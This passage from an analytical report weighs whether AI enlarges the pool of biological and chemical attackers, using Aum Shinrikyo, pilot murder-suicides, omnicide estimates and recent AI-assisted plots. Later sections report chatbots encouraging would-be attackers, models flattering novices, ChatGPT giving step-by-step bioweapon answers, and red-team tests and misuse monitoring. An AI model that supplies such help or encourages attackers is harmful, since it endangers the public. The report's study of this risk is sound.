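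Other groups may also have tried to cause mass casualties. Nobody outside Aum knew about its 1990 releases, and the samples from 1993 were not tested until the cult had killed people by other means. If Asahara had lost interest that autumn, today's records might list Aum as a strange sect suspected of murdering a lawyer. A group that failed at the same stage and then gave up could easily be missing from the data. This weakens the scarcity reading by an unknown amount, since it is equally possible that no such group existed.

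The capability reading has a similar weakness, because Aum was so unusual that its failures may reflect the group itself more than the difficulty of making biological weapons. Bleek thinks that Aum's incompetence explains its failure as much as the inherent difficulty of the work does, and that later groups may be more competent. If so, Rosenau's conclusion would be too reassuring even without AI.

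Intent at Aum was also concentrated in very few people. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks, while many ordinary members helped without knowing what they were helping with. The scientists might never have sought a mass-casualty weapon on their own, but once Asahara wanted one, he could use the abilities of everyone who obeyed him. An attempt rate that treats people as independent doesn't account for this. The rarity of attacks among so many trained biologists is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because biologists who don't want mass death can still end up working for someone who does.

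### Persistence and the police

Aum kept going after failures that would have discouraged most people. It switched from one bacterium to another, then to chemical weapons, and it replaced the truck that caught fire with a better one. "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error," Danzig and colleagues write, in a passage that Fox News quotes. They compare the danger to Russian roulette, in which players cannot predict the next chamber from a run of empty ones.

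The comparison fits the chemical programme better than the biological one. Aum went from its first sarin to the deaths in Matsumoto in about a year, by trial and error. Its biological programme still had no working weapon after five years, and every attempt failed, including the last, five days before the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that chemists need weeks to make a weapon and biologists need months. Aum's case suggests that this is much too short for biologists without the right training. Persistence seems to help only when people can find out what went wrong.

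Aum's pace also suggests that attackers may not have had enough time since Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. More than four years passed between Asahara's order for a biological weapon and the attack in Matsumoto. A group that started in May 2025 and took as long would not strike until the summer of 2029. AI might shorten the delay, but the lack of an attack after eighteen months would be unsurprising even if a similar group were already at work.

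Police inaction gave the cult most of the time it needed. Investigators found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home in 1989 but did not pursue the group seriously. Parents, neighbours, former members and journalists complained about the group for years. The Los Angeles Times reported that, after the subway attack, evidence that had been available all along quickly led to Aum. Part of the problem was that Japan had no law against making poison gas.

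Even this feeble policing badly damaged the programme. The arrests of 1990 made Aum abandon its first weapons sites. In January 1995, a newspaper report of sarin traces near its compound led the leaders to destroy their stored sarin. The prospect of a raid in March then made them bring the subway attack forward, and Tsuchiya had to improvise a batch about half as pure as the one used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues believe the attack would have been considerably deadlier if Aum had kept its earlier stock. Nakagawa thought Aum would have achieved mass production with a few more years.

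So few people died in Tokyo partly because of a newspaper story and a search warrant, not only because Aum lacked skill. A more alert police force could also have arrested the leaders for the Sakamoto murders before Asahara ordered his first biological weapon. A group like Aum was unusually unlikely to be stopped in Japan at that time. Police elsewhere have since paid more attention to terrorism, so Aum is a poor guide to how long a similar group would survive today.

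### Would AI have helped?

A capable model could have addressed Aum's most obvious weakness, Endo's work outside his field. It might also have made it easier for Aum to get expert help while staying secret. Aum could not consult a bacteriologist without trusting an outsider. With a chatbot, a group doesn't have to recruit an expert or worry about that person's conscience, although the developer may be monitoring its use. In this respect, AI would matter more to a secretive group than to a state, which can hire experts.

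People disagree about how far advice can replace practice. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, helped to design an exam on the practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better on it than 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Götting came to suspect that people call such knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in their heads. But answering questions about a failed experiment is different from doing the experiment, and laboratory trials with novices test more directly whether advice can replace practice.

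Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns novices making known types of weapon. Endo had far more training than a novice, as well as staff, money and years to work. A model that could reliably help a novice produce a working weapon would have more than made up for what he lacked. If the model could only explain the steps, Aum might well have failed anyway.

AI might also have helped Aum plan the attack. Transformer suggests that with today's models Aum might not have fumbled the release in Tokyo, and that a better release could have killed hundreds or even thousands. Manheim agrees that the group had not worked out this part of the attack. The suggestion deserves attention because most tests of models cover how to make a weapon, and few cover how to use it. But Aum also had only two days to prepare, and a model could not have delayed the police raid.

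AI advice would have helped least with how Aum made decisions. An engineer predicted the truck fire and Tsuchiya objected to the inferior method, but their superiors overruled them both. Asahara might have listened to a model more readily than to a junior chemist, or he might have treated it like everyone else who contradicted him. Transformer reports that two leading models tested in early 2026 tended to confuse novices, partly by flattering them. A model that praised Endo's work would have given Asahara another reason to believe the programme was going well. From a less flattering model, he could have learned in 1990 that the liquid in his tanks was harmless, and he might then have turned to chemistry three years sooner.

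## Why do so few people seek mass casualties, and who are the exceptions?

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders set out to kill on an enormous scale, but most terrorists never do. Researchers have offered several reasons, all of which have exceptions. Some are about how many deaths attackers want, and others are about which weapons they are willing to use.

### Reasons for restraint

Many terrorists kill to get attention or to force concessions from a government, and a massacre may not help with either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists publicity, legitimacy and recruitment among terrorist organisations' goals. Brian Jenkins, a longtime terrorism specialist at RAND, wrote in 1975 that terrorists wanted many people watching rather than many people dead. He later revised this claim because many newer terrorists seemed to want both, and al-Qaeda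 got both on September 11. Publicity can also be a reason to choose an exotic weapon. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti raises the possibility that someone would want to cause an epidemic because the method is new and would shock people.

Attackers may also fear harming their own side. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. Olvera writes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that one reason is that nobody can time or aim a virus, and vaccinating one's own people beforehand would reveal the plan. Righetti notes that Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread through a population as Ebola can.

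This fear is weaker when the attacker expects the disease to infect mainly the enemy. In 1763 Sir Jeffery Amherst, a British commander in North America, urged one of his officers to infect Native Americans with smallpox, which had already killed far more of them than guns had. Transformer reports that nobody knows how many of that year's deaths resulted from his plan. The fear is also weaker for someone who acts alone and has few people to protect.

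A group that depends on supporters has to consider what they will accept, a constraint that someone who belongs to no group doesn't face. Lucey (2021), in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, a master's thesis on Aum and Islamic State, cites scholars who think the threat of international reprisal also puts most groups off weapons of mass destruction. Islamic State was an exception, using chemical weapons repeatedly and still attracting tens of thousands of foreign recruits. A coalition of states was already bombing it, so the threat of reprisal gave it little further reason to hold back.

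The last reason is that simple weapons usually work better. Olvera's interviewees thought that for almost any goal a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable than a disease. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the history of terrorism in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. They write that terrorists were finding new uses for knives and vehicles while presidents and prime ministers were warning about weapons of mass destruction. They cite a checklist of nine qualities that make a weapon attractive to terrorists, such as being reliable, obtainable and uncomplicated, and only one, destructiveness, is about the amount of harm. Nobody has tested the checklist against data, as they acknowledge, but it fits what most attackers have done.

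It fits September 11 less well. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft because of its "scale and complexity", according to the official inquiry that Righetti quotes, but they went ahead anyway. Still, the plot relied on ordinary airliners and flight lessons, and the hijackers did not have to invent anything.

All of this assumes that attackers weigh costs and benefits, and some do not. Righetti notes that many writers consider terrorists poor strategists. Gary Ackerman, a specialist on these weapons cited by Lucey, suggests that some leaders are drawn to them for psychological or even fetishistic reasons. Aum's interest in earthquake machines would be an example. The cost-benefit argument can explain why most terrorists choose bombs and guns, but it gives little reason to expect restraint from a leader who wants a particular weapon for its own sake.

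### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both wanted to kill large numbers of people, and both tried to get unconventional weapons. Before September 2001, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist and claimed to have material for a bomb, which was almost certainly untrue. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s. Glazzard and colleagues write that the group developed some potentially viable chemical devices but has never shown a serious ability to use such weapons. Its Iraqi branch got no further than the chlorine bombs described earlier.

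Islamic State had far more resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It made mustard agent between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations, and it killed most of its victims with guns and explosives. Lucey concludes that a group is more likely to pursue chemical weapons if it has a safe haven, or if it can change its technical approach after a failure. Islamic State had a safe haven for years, but its chemical weapons were still crude.

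These two groups count against the view that a shortage of intent explains everything, because they had the motive, money and people but lacked the ability. Glazzard and colleagues also argue that unconventional weapons are rare largely because they are hard to make and use. But both groups treated such weapons as a sideline. A group that cared only about the number of deaths might have put more effort into contagious disease than either seems to have done. A RAND study that Righetti cites found no sign that even COVID-19 had made biological weapons more prominent in their thinking.

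The number of people who share such a group's aims can change quickly. Righetti reports that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and that half the attackers had no connection to a group. An attempt rate measured in a decade with few attacks could be several times too low for the next decade.

### The anthrax letters and the Orlando shooting

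In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

If the FBI was right, one of the country's leading anthrax specialists, with access to live anthrax, killed five people. The gunman in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 with legally bought weapons and no training from a terrorist group. Someone who wants to kill dozens therefore has little reason to spend years learning microbiology, particularly in a country where guns are easy to buy.

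But the comparison is weaker evidence about the two weapons than it appears. Ivins probably did not want mass casualties. Righetti mentions the suspicion that he hoped to win political support for his vaccine research, and in the first letters the sender told recipients to take penicillin, which someone who wanted them all dead would be unlikely to do. The gunman was trying to kill as many people as he could. The comparison is also between an exceptionally deadly shooting, one of a great many, and the only fatal biological attack in the United States since the 1980s.

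No lone gunman has killed a thousand people, so anyone who wanted to kill ten thousand would have to choose another method. The Orlando shooting shows why an attacker with ordinary ambitions would ignore biological weapons. But the developers' thresholds are meant for someone with much larger ambitions, and the shooting is not evidence of what that person would do.

### People who want humanity to end

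Some people think all or most of humanity should die out. Torres surveyed such "omnicidal" beliefs in a 2018 paper, which Righetti uses for one of his estimates. The believers include apocalyptic groups that hope to save the world by destroying it, misanthropes who hate people or want to end all suffering, and radical environmentalists who want industry to collapse or the population to shrink. Torres found people online who said they would welcome a new disease. Someone who wants everyone to die has little reason to share the usual worry about harming their own side.

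Hardly any of these people become violent. Antinatalists, for instance, think it wrong to have children, and nearly all are peaceful, although one bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025. Torres describes 15 cases of violence by people with such views. Righetti thinks only about three of these people came close to wanting an epidemic: Seiichi Endo of Aum, the school shooter Eric Harris, and Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial society. Even Kaczynski is a doubtful example, because he spent 17 years mailing bombs to chosen targets and killed three people.

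Righetti also estimates how often such beliefs might lead to an attempt. He uses the size of online forums and the number of web searches to estimate that about 330,000 American adults hold a belief whose extreme version could justify an epidemic, and that about 27,000 of them hold the extreme version. He assumes that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 extremists act in a given year, as in other violent movements, and that 10% to 50% of those who act would try to start an epidemic. His median estimate is one attempt every ten years among all American adults, and one every 110 years among those with a science degree.

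The 90% range for the first result runs from one attempt in 180 years to almost two a year, which is too wide to be very informative. Forum membership is a poor measure of belief, since people join out of curiosity or to make trouble. The 10% to 50% figure is a guess, and it looks high given that two of the three closest cases involved bombs or guns. But Righetti thinks the method misses people who first want to commit violence and later find a justification, so he treats the result as a lower bound.

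### States

Several governments have had the scientists, laboratories and money that terrorists lack. The Soviet Union kept a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and as far as anyone knows it never used them in a war. A government has territory that an enemy can strike, and it faces the same problems of timing and aim that Olvera's interviewees described.

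Governments have used biological and chemical weapons when they did not fear retaliation in kind. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988. States' restraint therefore depends a good deal on what their enemies could do to them. We can infer little from it about a person with no territory to lose, and still less about someone who plans to die in the attack.

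### Biologists

We can look for intent more directly by studying people who already have the means, such as the nearly 10,000 who earn American doctorates in biology and medicine each year. Transformer describes the rarity of attacks as reassuring given that number. Most of the experts it interviewed still worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices, and it gives the example of a disgruntled virology researcher.

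The rarity of people who want mass casualties is more reassuring if few people could carry out an attack. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 academics and doctoral students. After allowing for skills and equipment, he was left with 6,000 to 10,000, and perhaps up to three times as many with private industry included. Michael Montague began with 400,000 to 700,000 people but estimated that only 40 to 70 had the special knowledge, the right equipment and long unsupervised access to a laboratory. The two disagreed about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working at night.

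The difference matters because a small group can avoid violence for a long time by chance. If nobody in a group makes an attempt, the record can rule out (with 95% confidence) only rates above about three divided by the number of person-years observed. If 20,000 Americans had been able to make such a weapon for the last 25 years and none had tried, those 500,000 person-years would rule out an attempt rate above roughly one in 170,000 a year. With 50 people, the same record would rule out only rates above roughly one in 400 a year. Neither result would show that the rate is as low as one in a million.

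Biologists' apparently clean record is therefore weaker evidence that intent is rare than the figure of 10,000 doctorates a year suggests, because most of those graduates never had the means. If Ivins did send the letters, the record also includes at least one attack.

### Airline pilots

Pilots are a better test, because there are many of them and each can kill a hundred or more people on an ordinary working day. Jenkins and Butterworth (2023) found only six deliberate airline crashes by pilots in more than a billion commercial flights over 40 years. Righetti counts six attempts at murder-suicide by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024. With his figure of about 333,000 pilots, that is one attempt a year for every three million pilots.

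That rate is probably too low. The figure of 333,000 is recent, and there were far fewer pilots in 1970. The number of cases is also uncertain. Investigators seem to call a crash deliberate only when the evidence is overwhelming (Kenedi et al., 2016, *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*). The Japan Times (2022) reported preliminary evidence that a pilot had deliberately crashed a China Eastern jet that March. If confirmed, it would be the fourth such case since 2013, bringing the deaths to 554. That total appears to include Malaysia Airlines flight 370, whose disappearance nobody has fully explained. If all four were deliberate, the rate for those years was about one in 800,000, nearly four times Righetti's figure.

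Even at the lower rate, pilots would be about twenty times as likely to crash an airliner on purpose as American adults are to commit a public mass shooting. Righetti calculates that about one in 66 million American adults commits one each year. One explanation for the difference is that a pilot already has the means and needs no preparation, so a decision made in a bad hour is enough.

The motive is usually different, however. Kenedi and colleagues excluded political and religious terrorism and found 13 murder-suicides by pilots of all kinds, six of them on commercial airliners. The pilots' problems included debt, legal trouble, conflict at work, mental illness and failing relationships. Many seem to have wanted to die and not to have cared who died with them. Someone who is willing to cause mass death but doesn't especially want it would seldom persist through months of laboratory work.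 Righetti counts a person as seriously pursuing an epidemic weapon only after at least a month of sustained effort, and he expects such attempts to be more than ten times rarer than murder by pilots.

Yet his final rate for people with doctorates in laboratory biology is 0.3 per million a year, or about one in 3.3 million, almost the same as his rate for pilots. He gives biologists a higher rate than other graduates because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. His reasoning is plausible, but it cancels the tenfold reduction for the most skilled group. The reduction still applies to other science graduates, whose rate he puts at one in 33 million.

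### What these groups reveal about the public

Pilots and biologists are not a random sample of people. Doctors screen pilots for mental illness and monitor them for drug and alcohol problems, and pilots have good careers to lose. Pilots also watch each other. In five of the six airliner cases that Kenedi and colleagues found, the pilot had been left alone in the cockpit. In the sixth, on a Japanese flight in 1982, the crew fought the captain for the controls and saved 147 people. Biologists go through years of training and usually share a laboratory. Someone working alone at home with a chatbot would have no colleague to intervene.

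All this suggests that an unsupervised member of the public would be more dangerous than a pilot with the same power. It is hard to say by how much, because screening may do little. Werfelman (2016), in *No Clear Pattern*, reports that an analysis of such cases found no pattern of motives that could identify these pilots in advance. If doctors cannot recognise them, medical checks probably remove few, and pilots may be closer to the general public in this respect than they seem.

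Supervision can also fail for a whole group at once. Kenedi and colleagues found signs that pilot suicides cluster after news coverage of earlier ones. Two weeks after flight 370 disappeared, the pilot of another aircraft switched off the transponder and flew out over the sea. A publicised biological attack might inspire imitators in the same way.

The evidence from both professions has a bigger gap, because it covers only people who learned a skill for ordinary reasons and might later have turned violent. The September 11 hijackers, however, learned to fly because they wanted to attack. Their four crashes, which Kenedi and colleagues excluded, killed about four times as many people as all 18 aircraft murder-suicides in the study, including those by passengers. So the evidence from pilots and biologists gives some indication of how often capable people become killers, but very little of how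 many would-be killers would acquire the ability if it were easier to get.

### Two kinds of scarcity

The attempt rate for a biological or chemical attack combines two things that are easy to confuse:

*attempt rate = share of people who want mass death × share of those who would pursue it by difficult means*

The first share is small but clearly above zero. The United States had 158 public mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, nearly four a year, according to the data Righetti uses. The case histories described earlier include only about two people with science degrees, worldwide over thirty years, who might have chosen an epidemic weapon. Part of this difference must come from the second share, because people who want to kill strangers almost always choose a gun, a bomb or a vehicle. But part comes from the first, since most mass shooters kill fewer than ten people and may not want to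 kill thousands.

Making a weapon easier to build would affect the two groups differently. A man who wants to kill his former colleagues has no use for an epidemic, however easy it is to start. Someone who wanted thousands of deaths but settled for a bomb because a disease was too hard might choose the disease if it became easier. Some of the plotters in the START data who gave up on a CBRN weapon and planned a conventional attack may have belonged to this second group. The record rarely shows why they switched, so nobody can tell how many would have persisted with better help.

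The choice of weapon also depends on the alternatives. Olvera points out that AI can also help people plan bombings and cyberattacks. For an attacker who just wants the most reliable weapon, a disease would be worth the trouble only if it became easier relative to a bomb.

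## Does AI enlarge the pool of attackers?

Some AI developers argue that their own products could help people kill on a vast scale. Such killing takes both skill and the wish to do it, and very few people have both. AI could give the skill to people who already have the wish. The argument centers on people who would switch from a bomb to a disease if using a disease became easier.

### Ability and motive

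Dario Amodei made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He fears that malicious people of average ability will soon be able to rent an expert's intelligence. He also suggests that people with the skill to make a dangerous virus may be less likely to have the motive, because they have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose. He worries that the rare expert with bad intentions could "commit even larger-scale destruction than they could before" (quoted in Transformer).

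Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in 2024. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses his example, an AI system that helps someone make and use a biological weapon. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the people who might want such help the "apocalyptic residual", meaning the few who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home. Almost nobody would want to set one off, but among billions of people the exceptions could still destroy many cities.

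If Amodei is right about the negative correlation, AI would raise the share of able people who attempt an attack each year, as well as the number of able people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 experts can make a weapon and one in ten million of them tries each year, while one in a million members of the public would try each year if they could. The experts would make one attempt every thousand years. If AI then gave the same ability to a million members of the public, there would be about one attempt a year. The number of able people would have grown about a hundredfold and the number of attempts about a thousandfold. This increase could not have been predicted from the record of biologists, because it covers only the group less likely to try.

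The correlation is uncertain, though. Airline pilots are also trained, screened and well paid, yet they have crashed planes on purpose at a higher rate than American adults have committed mass shootings. Amodei's average malicious person may also lack more than knowledge. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists material and organisational barriers that remain for someone with the desire and the instructions. Such a person would still have to find supplies, work unnoticed for months and keep going after failures, and a chatbot that only gives advice wouldn't give them the patience to do so.

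Amodei is mainly predicting what will happen once far more capable models, which do much more than give advice, are widely available. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. The lack of an attack by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against him.

### Intent as a response to ease

The number of people who want a mass-casualty weapon may depend on how hard it is to get one, although Bostrom's term suggests a fixed group waiting for the means. Few people make serious plans for something they think impossible, so someone who fantasises about mass death might begin to plan once a competent helper is available.

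If better odds of success led more groups to try, AI would be more dangerous than if the number of attempts stayed the same. In the invented example based on Aum Shinrikyo, AI raised a group's chance of success tenfold, which made successful attacks ten times as frequent. If twice as many groups also tried, successful attacks would be twenty times as frequent.

The abandoned CBRN plots in the START data fit this idea, if the plotters switched to conventional attacks because those were easier. Islamic State fits it less well. Chemical weapons were easier for it than for almost any other group, but it still relied on guns and explosives. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Past attackers chose among the weapons they could get, so their choices are a poor guide to what similar people would do if the options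 changed.

Publicity could also create intent. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. If he meant it, public warnings helped start al-Qaeda's interest. Developers' announcements about dangerous models could have the same effect, though nobody has shown that they do. Pilot suicides cluster after news coverage, which is further evidence that people imitate what they hear about.

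COVID-19 is evidence against a strong effect of publicity. For more than two years people everywhere saw how much damage a virus could do, yet the RAND study mentioned earlier found no sign that jihadists had become more interested in biological weapons. But the pandemic didn't make a pathogen easier to build, so the finding is only weak evidence of how people would respond if building one became easier. It also concerns jihadists, who saw the virus spread among their own supporters. The pandemic might have made someone who wanted everyone to die more interested in such weapons.

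Intent also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that wars enlarge the pool of radicalised people with fighting experience, some of whom could then use AI. But it also predicts that dependence on local support will restrain many groups, so a rise in conventional terrorism would not necessarily bring a similar rise in interest in using disease as a weapon.

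European security services have not reported a new wave of attackers. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found threat assessments broadly stable from the year before. Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they mainly describe the period before or just after the first models reached their developers' thresholds. They also rate terrorism as a whole, so a few more people with an interest in biology would hardly change the rating.

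Earlier technologies give mixed evidence. Broekaret and Clarke note in a Hudson Institute essay that extremists recruited through social media for years before the platforms hired enough people to remove them. But they also criticise analysts for assuming that any new technology will bring mass radicalisation or violence.

### Can a chatbot create the motive?

Chatbots might strengthen a user's grievance as well as supply technical help. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), people who work to prevent abuse of online platforms describe chatbots that encouraged users who said they wanted to carry out an attack. One participant summarised the chatbots' response as "Follow your dreams." The chatbots' makers had designed them to be supportive, not to radicalise anyone.

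A British case shows why the effect is hard to measure. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A companion chatbot had encouraged him. But he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family before he began talking to it, so the chatbot may have reinforced a plan he already had. Jonathan Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism law, warned that chatbots could radicalise people, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published a critical examination of the evidence behind his warning.

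A chatbot could also talk someone out of an attack, and that conversation would probably never reach a court or a newspaper. Public cases therefore overstate the share of conversations that make an attack more likely. Even if chatbots increase violence overall, most of the extra attackers would presumably choose the same weapons as other attackers, so the effect on biological attacks would be small unless the chatbots also suggested biological weapons.

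### Plots that used AI

Police and court records have begun to show what attackers ask AI to do. ICCT's October 2026 study analyses twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. It covers only Europe and North America and leaves out the much more common use of AI for propaganda. ICCT has identified at least eleven such plots since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. The true number must be higher, because investigators learn of AI use only if they find the conversations or someone tells them.

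In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, an antinatalist, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to the FBI, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Few known attackers have come closer to combining a wish for human extinction with access to a chatbot, yet he used the chatbot to build a bomb, which he set off on a day when the clinic had no patients in it.

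*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Indian investigators identified the driver of the car as a doctor, and several of the people they arrested were also doctors. These educated people had a motive and access to a chatbot, and they chose explosives. Their medical training was closer to laboratory skill than most terrorists get, though not the same. The same year, police in Gujarat arrested another doctor, whom they linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch and accused of preparing to make ricin. Educated jihadists therefore vary in the weapons they prefer, although ricin could not have started an epidemic.

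Other cases are still allegations. In May 2026 French police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man over a suspected plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris. Investigators said he had used AI in planning it, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. The Sydney and Lahore cases described earlier involved a gun and a bomb.

AI seems to be replacing some of the help that lone attackers used to get from terrorist groups. Islamic State used to rely on members in war zones to contact sympathisers abroad through social media and urge them to attack. El Mostrador's *¿Y si Al Qaeda usa la IA para organizar ataques terroristas?* (2026) reports that Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told the German broadcaster DW that people who act alone now turn to chatbots for some of this help, though he does not think that AI has replaced human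 planners. The change could increase the number of lone actors, because they would no longer need a contact in a terrorist group. It could also leave some of them less committed, because human planners supplied motivation as well as advice.

The small number of known plots limits what anyone can infer about rare preferences. If one in twenty AI-using plotters wanted a chemical or biological weapon, a random sample of twelve would have a 54% chance of including none. Finding none would therefore be good evidence only that the preference is uncommon. A study would need about 60 plots to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

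### Boko Haram

Juelich (2026) gives more detailed evidence in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. In the summer of 2025 and early 2026, she held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria. They said that the group had begun using AI years earlier and had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other models.

The two main factions used AI to identify captured weapons, make bombs more powerful, plan attacks and study failures, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, but had since learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. One faction also used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches, but 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according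 to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected Boko Haram commanders to use AI models, and both of the group's factions set up units to query them. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access. In such a group, a handful of commanders would decide whether to pursue biological weapons, as a handful of leaders did at Aum Shinrikyo.

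A former commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Aum's chemists learned by trial and error, at considerable risk to themselves. If AI reduces failures, a persistent group would need less time and give the police fewer chances to notice it. But Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, or claim that any attack would have failed without it. Former members could easily credit a chatbot with improvements that came from experience.

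Some of the mid-level commanders and technical specialists interviewed said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, and some expressed openness to using them. Its known uses of AI were nevertheless conventional, and neither faction has acquired a CBRN weapon, according to ADF Magazine. This fits the view that people are more likely to intend an attack when it is easier, because the group was interested but put its effort into weapons that already worked. It would look the same if the interest was idle talk. The interviews can't settle which it was, since the interviewees may not know what their leaders seriously considered.

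ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although HSToday describes training sessions that continued into 2025. Most of their experience therefore predates the models that developers have treated as reaching their thresholds. The study is strong evidence that a violent organisation will adopt AI quickly and pay for subscriptions, but it does not test what such an organisation would do with a model that could reliably help it make a biological weapon.

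Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* carries an extract in which Juelich gives another example of AI replacing a specialist. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. AI appears to have given ability to a group that already had the motive, as Amodei feared. The weapon was again one the group already understood and wanted.

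### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatbot companies can see requests from hundreds of millions of people, a much larger sample than attackers and former fighters. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked about making and using biological weapons and poisons after an update in the summer of 2025. According to a summary by the Romanian news site Digi24, the models gave step-by-step answers, some of which experts judged accurate enough to be lethal. In early 2026 one user asked about altering measles so that an outbreak would resist the vaccine, and another asked about ricin. OpenAI blocked the accounts but did not report the requests to the police, which American law did not require.

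Hundreds of people is a lot compared with the 541 in START's database of individuals, but very few compared with the roughly 2.5 billion requests that ChatGPT receives each day. The attempt rate depends on how many of those hundreds of users meant to hurt people on a large scale.

Curiosity probably explains many of the requests. A student may have read about an outbreak, a novelist may need a plot, and someone else may want to check whether a headline about AI and biological weapons is true. Finding the answer once took weeks in a library, but asking a chatbot takes almost no effort, so a detailed question is now a weaker sign of intent.

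Other people ask in order to test the safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed organisation, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely useful" information, according to El Mostrador. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Both exercises are evidence of what models will supply, but not of demand, since the people asking had no wish to attack anyone. A company that saw only the text of their requests might have counted them as dangerous users.

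Many of those who do mean harm probably have a single victim in mind. The Journal's total includes poisons, an old method of murder, as well as biological weapons, so it may include several would-be murderers for each person who wants an epidemic.

Even an excellent detection system would have trouble picking out the rare serious case. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, eight of whom are planning a mass-casualty attack. If the system flags all eight and wrongly flags only one in two million of the others, it will flag about 400 innocent people. Only about 2% of the flagged users would be planning an attack.

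Later behaviour would distinguish the three groups better than the first question does. A curious person usually stops after an answer or two. Someone preparing an attack is more likely to return for weeks, describe real problems in a laboratory and look for supplies or a target. Investigators could check for these signs, but OpenAI decided not to report the requests, so the police could not use its information to do so. Reporting everyone would have exposed many harmless people to investigation. As a result, the public knows how many alarming questions were asked but not how many attempts were made.

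The count also doesn't show that interest has grown. OpenAI told the Journal that it built a system in 2025 to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons, so the number of known cases would have risen that year even if people asked no more often than before. A careful attacker could avoid being counted by splitting a project into innocent-looking questions, using another company's product or running a model on a private computer, so the count isn't an upper limit on intent either.

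### What selection hides about weapon preference

The known attackers who used AI mostly wanted help with bombs, guns and ordinary military problems. This is evidence that AI has not so far drawn many violent people towards using disease as a weapon. These cases also support the first half of Amodei's argument, because people with a motive did turn to AI for skills they lacked. The second half, that some such people will choose to kill millions once they can, remains untested, because nobody has shown that these attackers had a model good enough to make that choice realistic.

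Safeguards may distort the pattern. Developers built their strictest protections for CBRN weapons, so chatbots are probably more likely to refuse questions about pathogens than questions about tactics or guns. An attacker who asked about both pathogens and bombs might end up with a bomb because the chatbot helped with the bomb. He would then appear in the case file to prefer explosives, even though the safeguards had partly created that preference. Only the full conversation could show this, and police rarely publish it.

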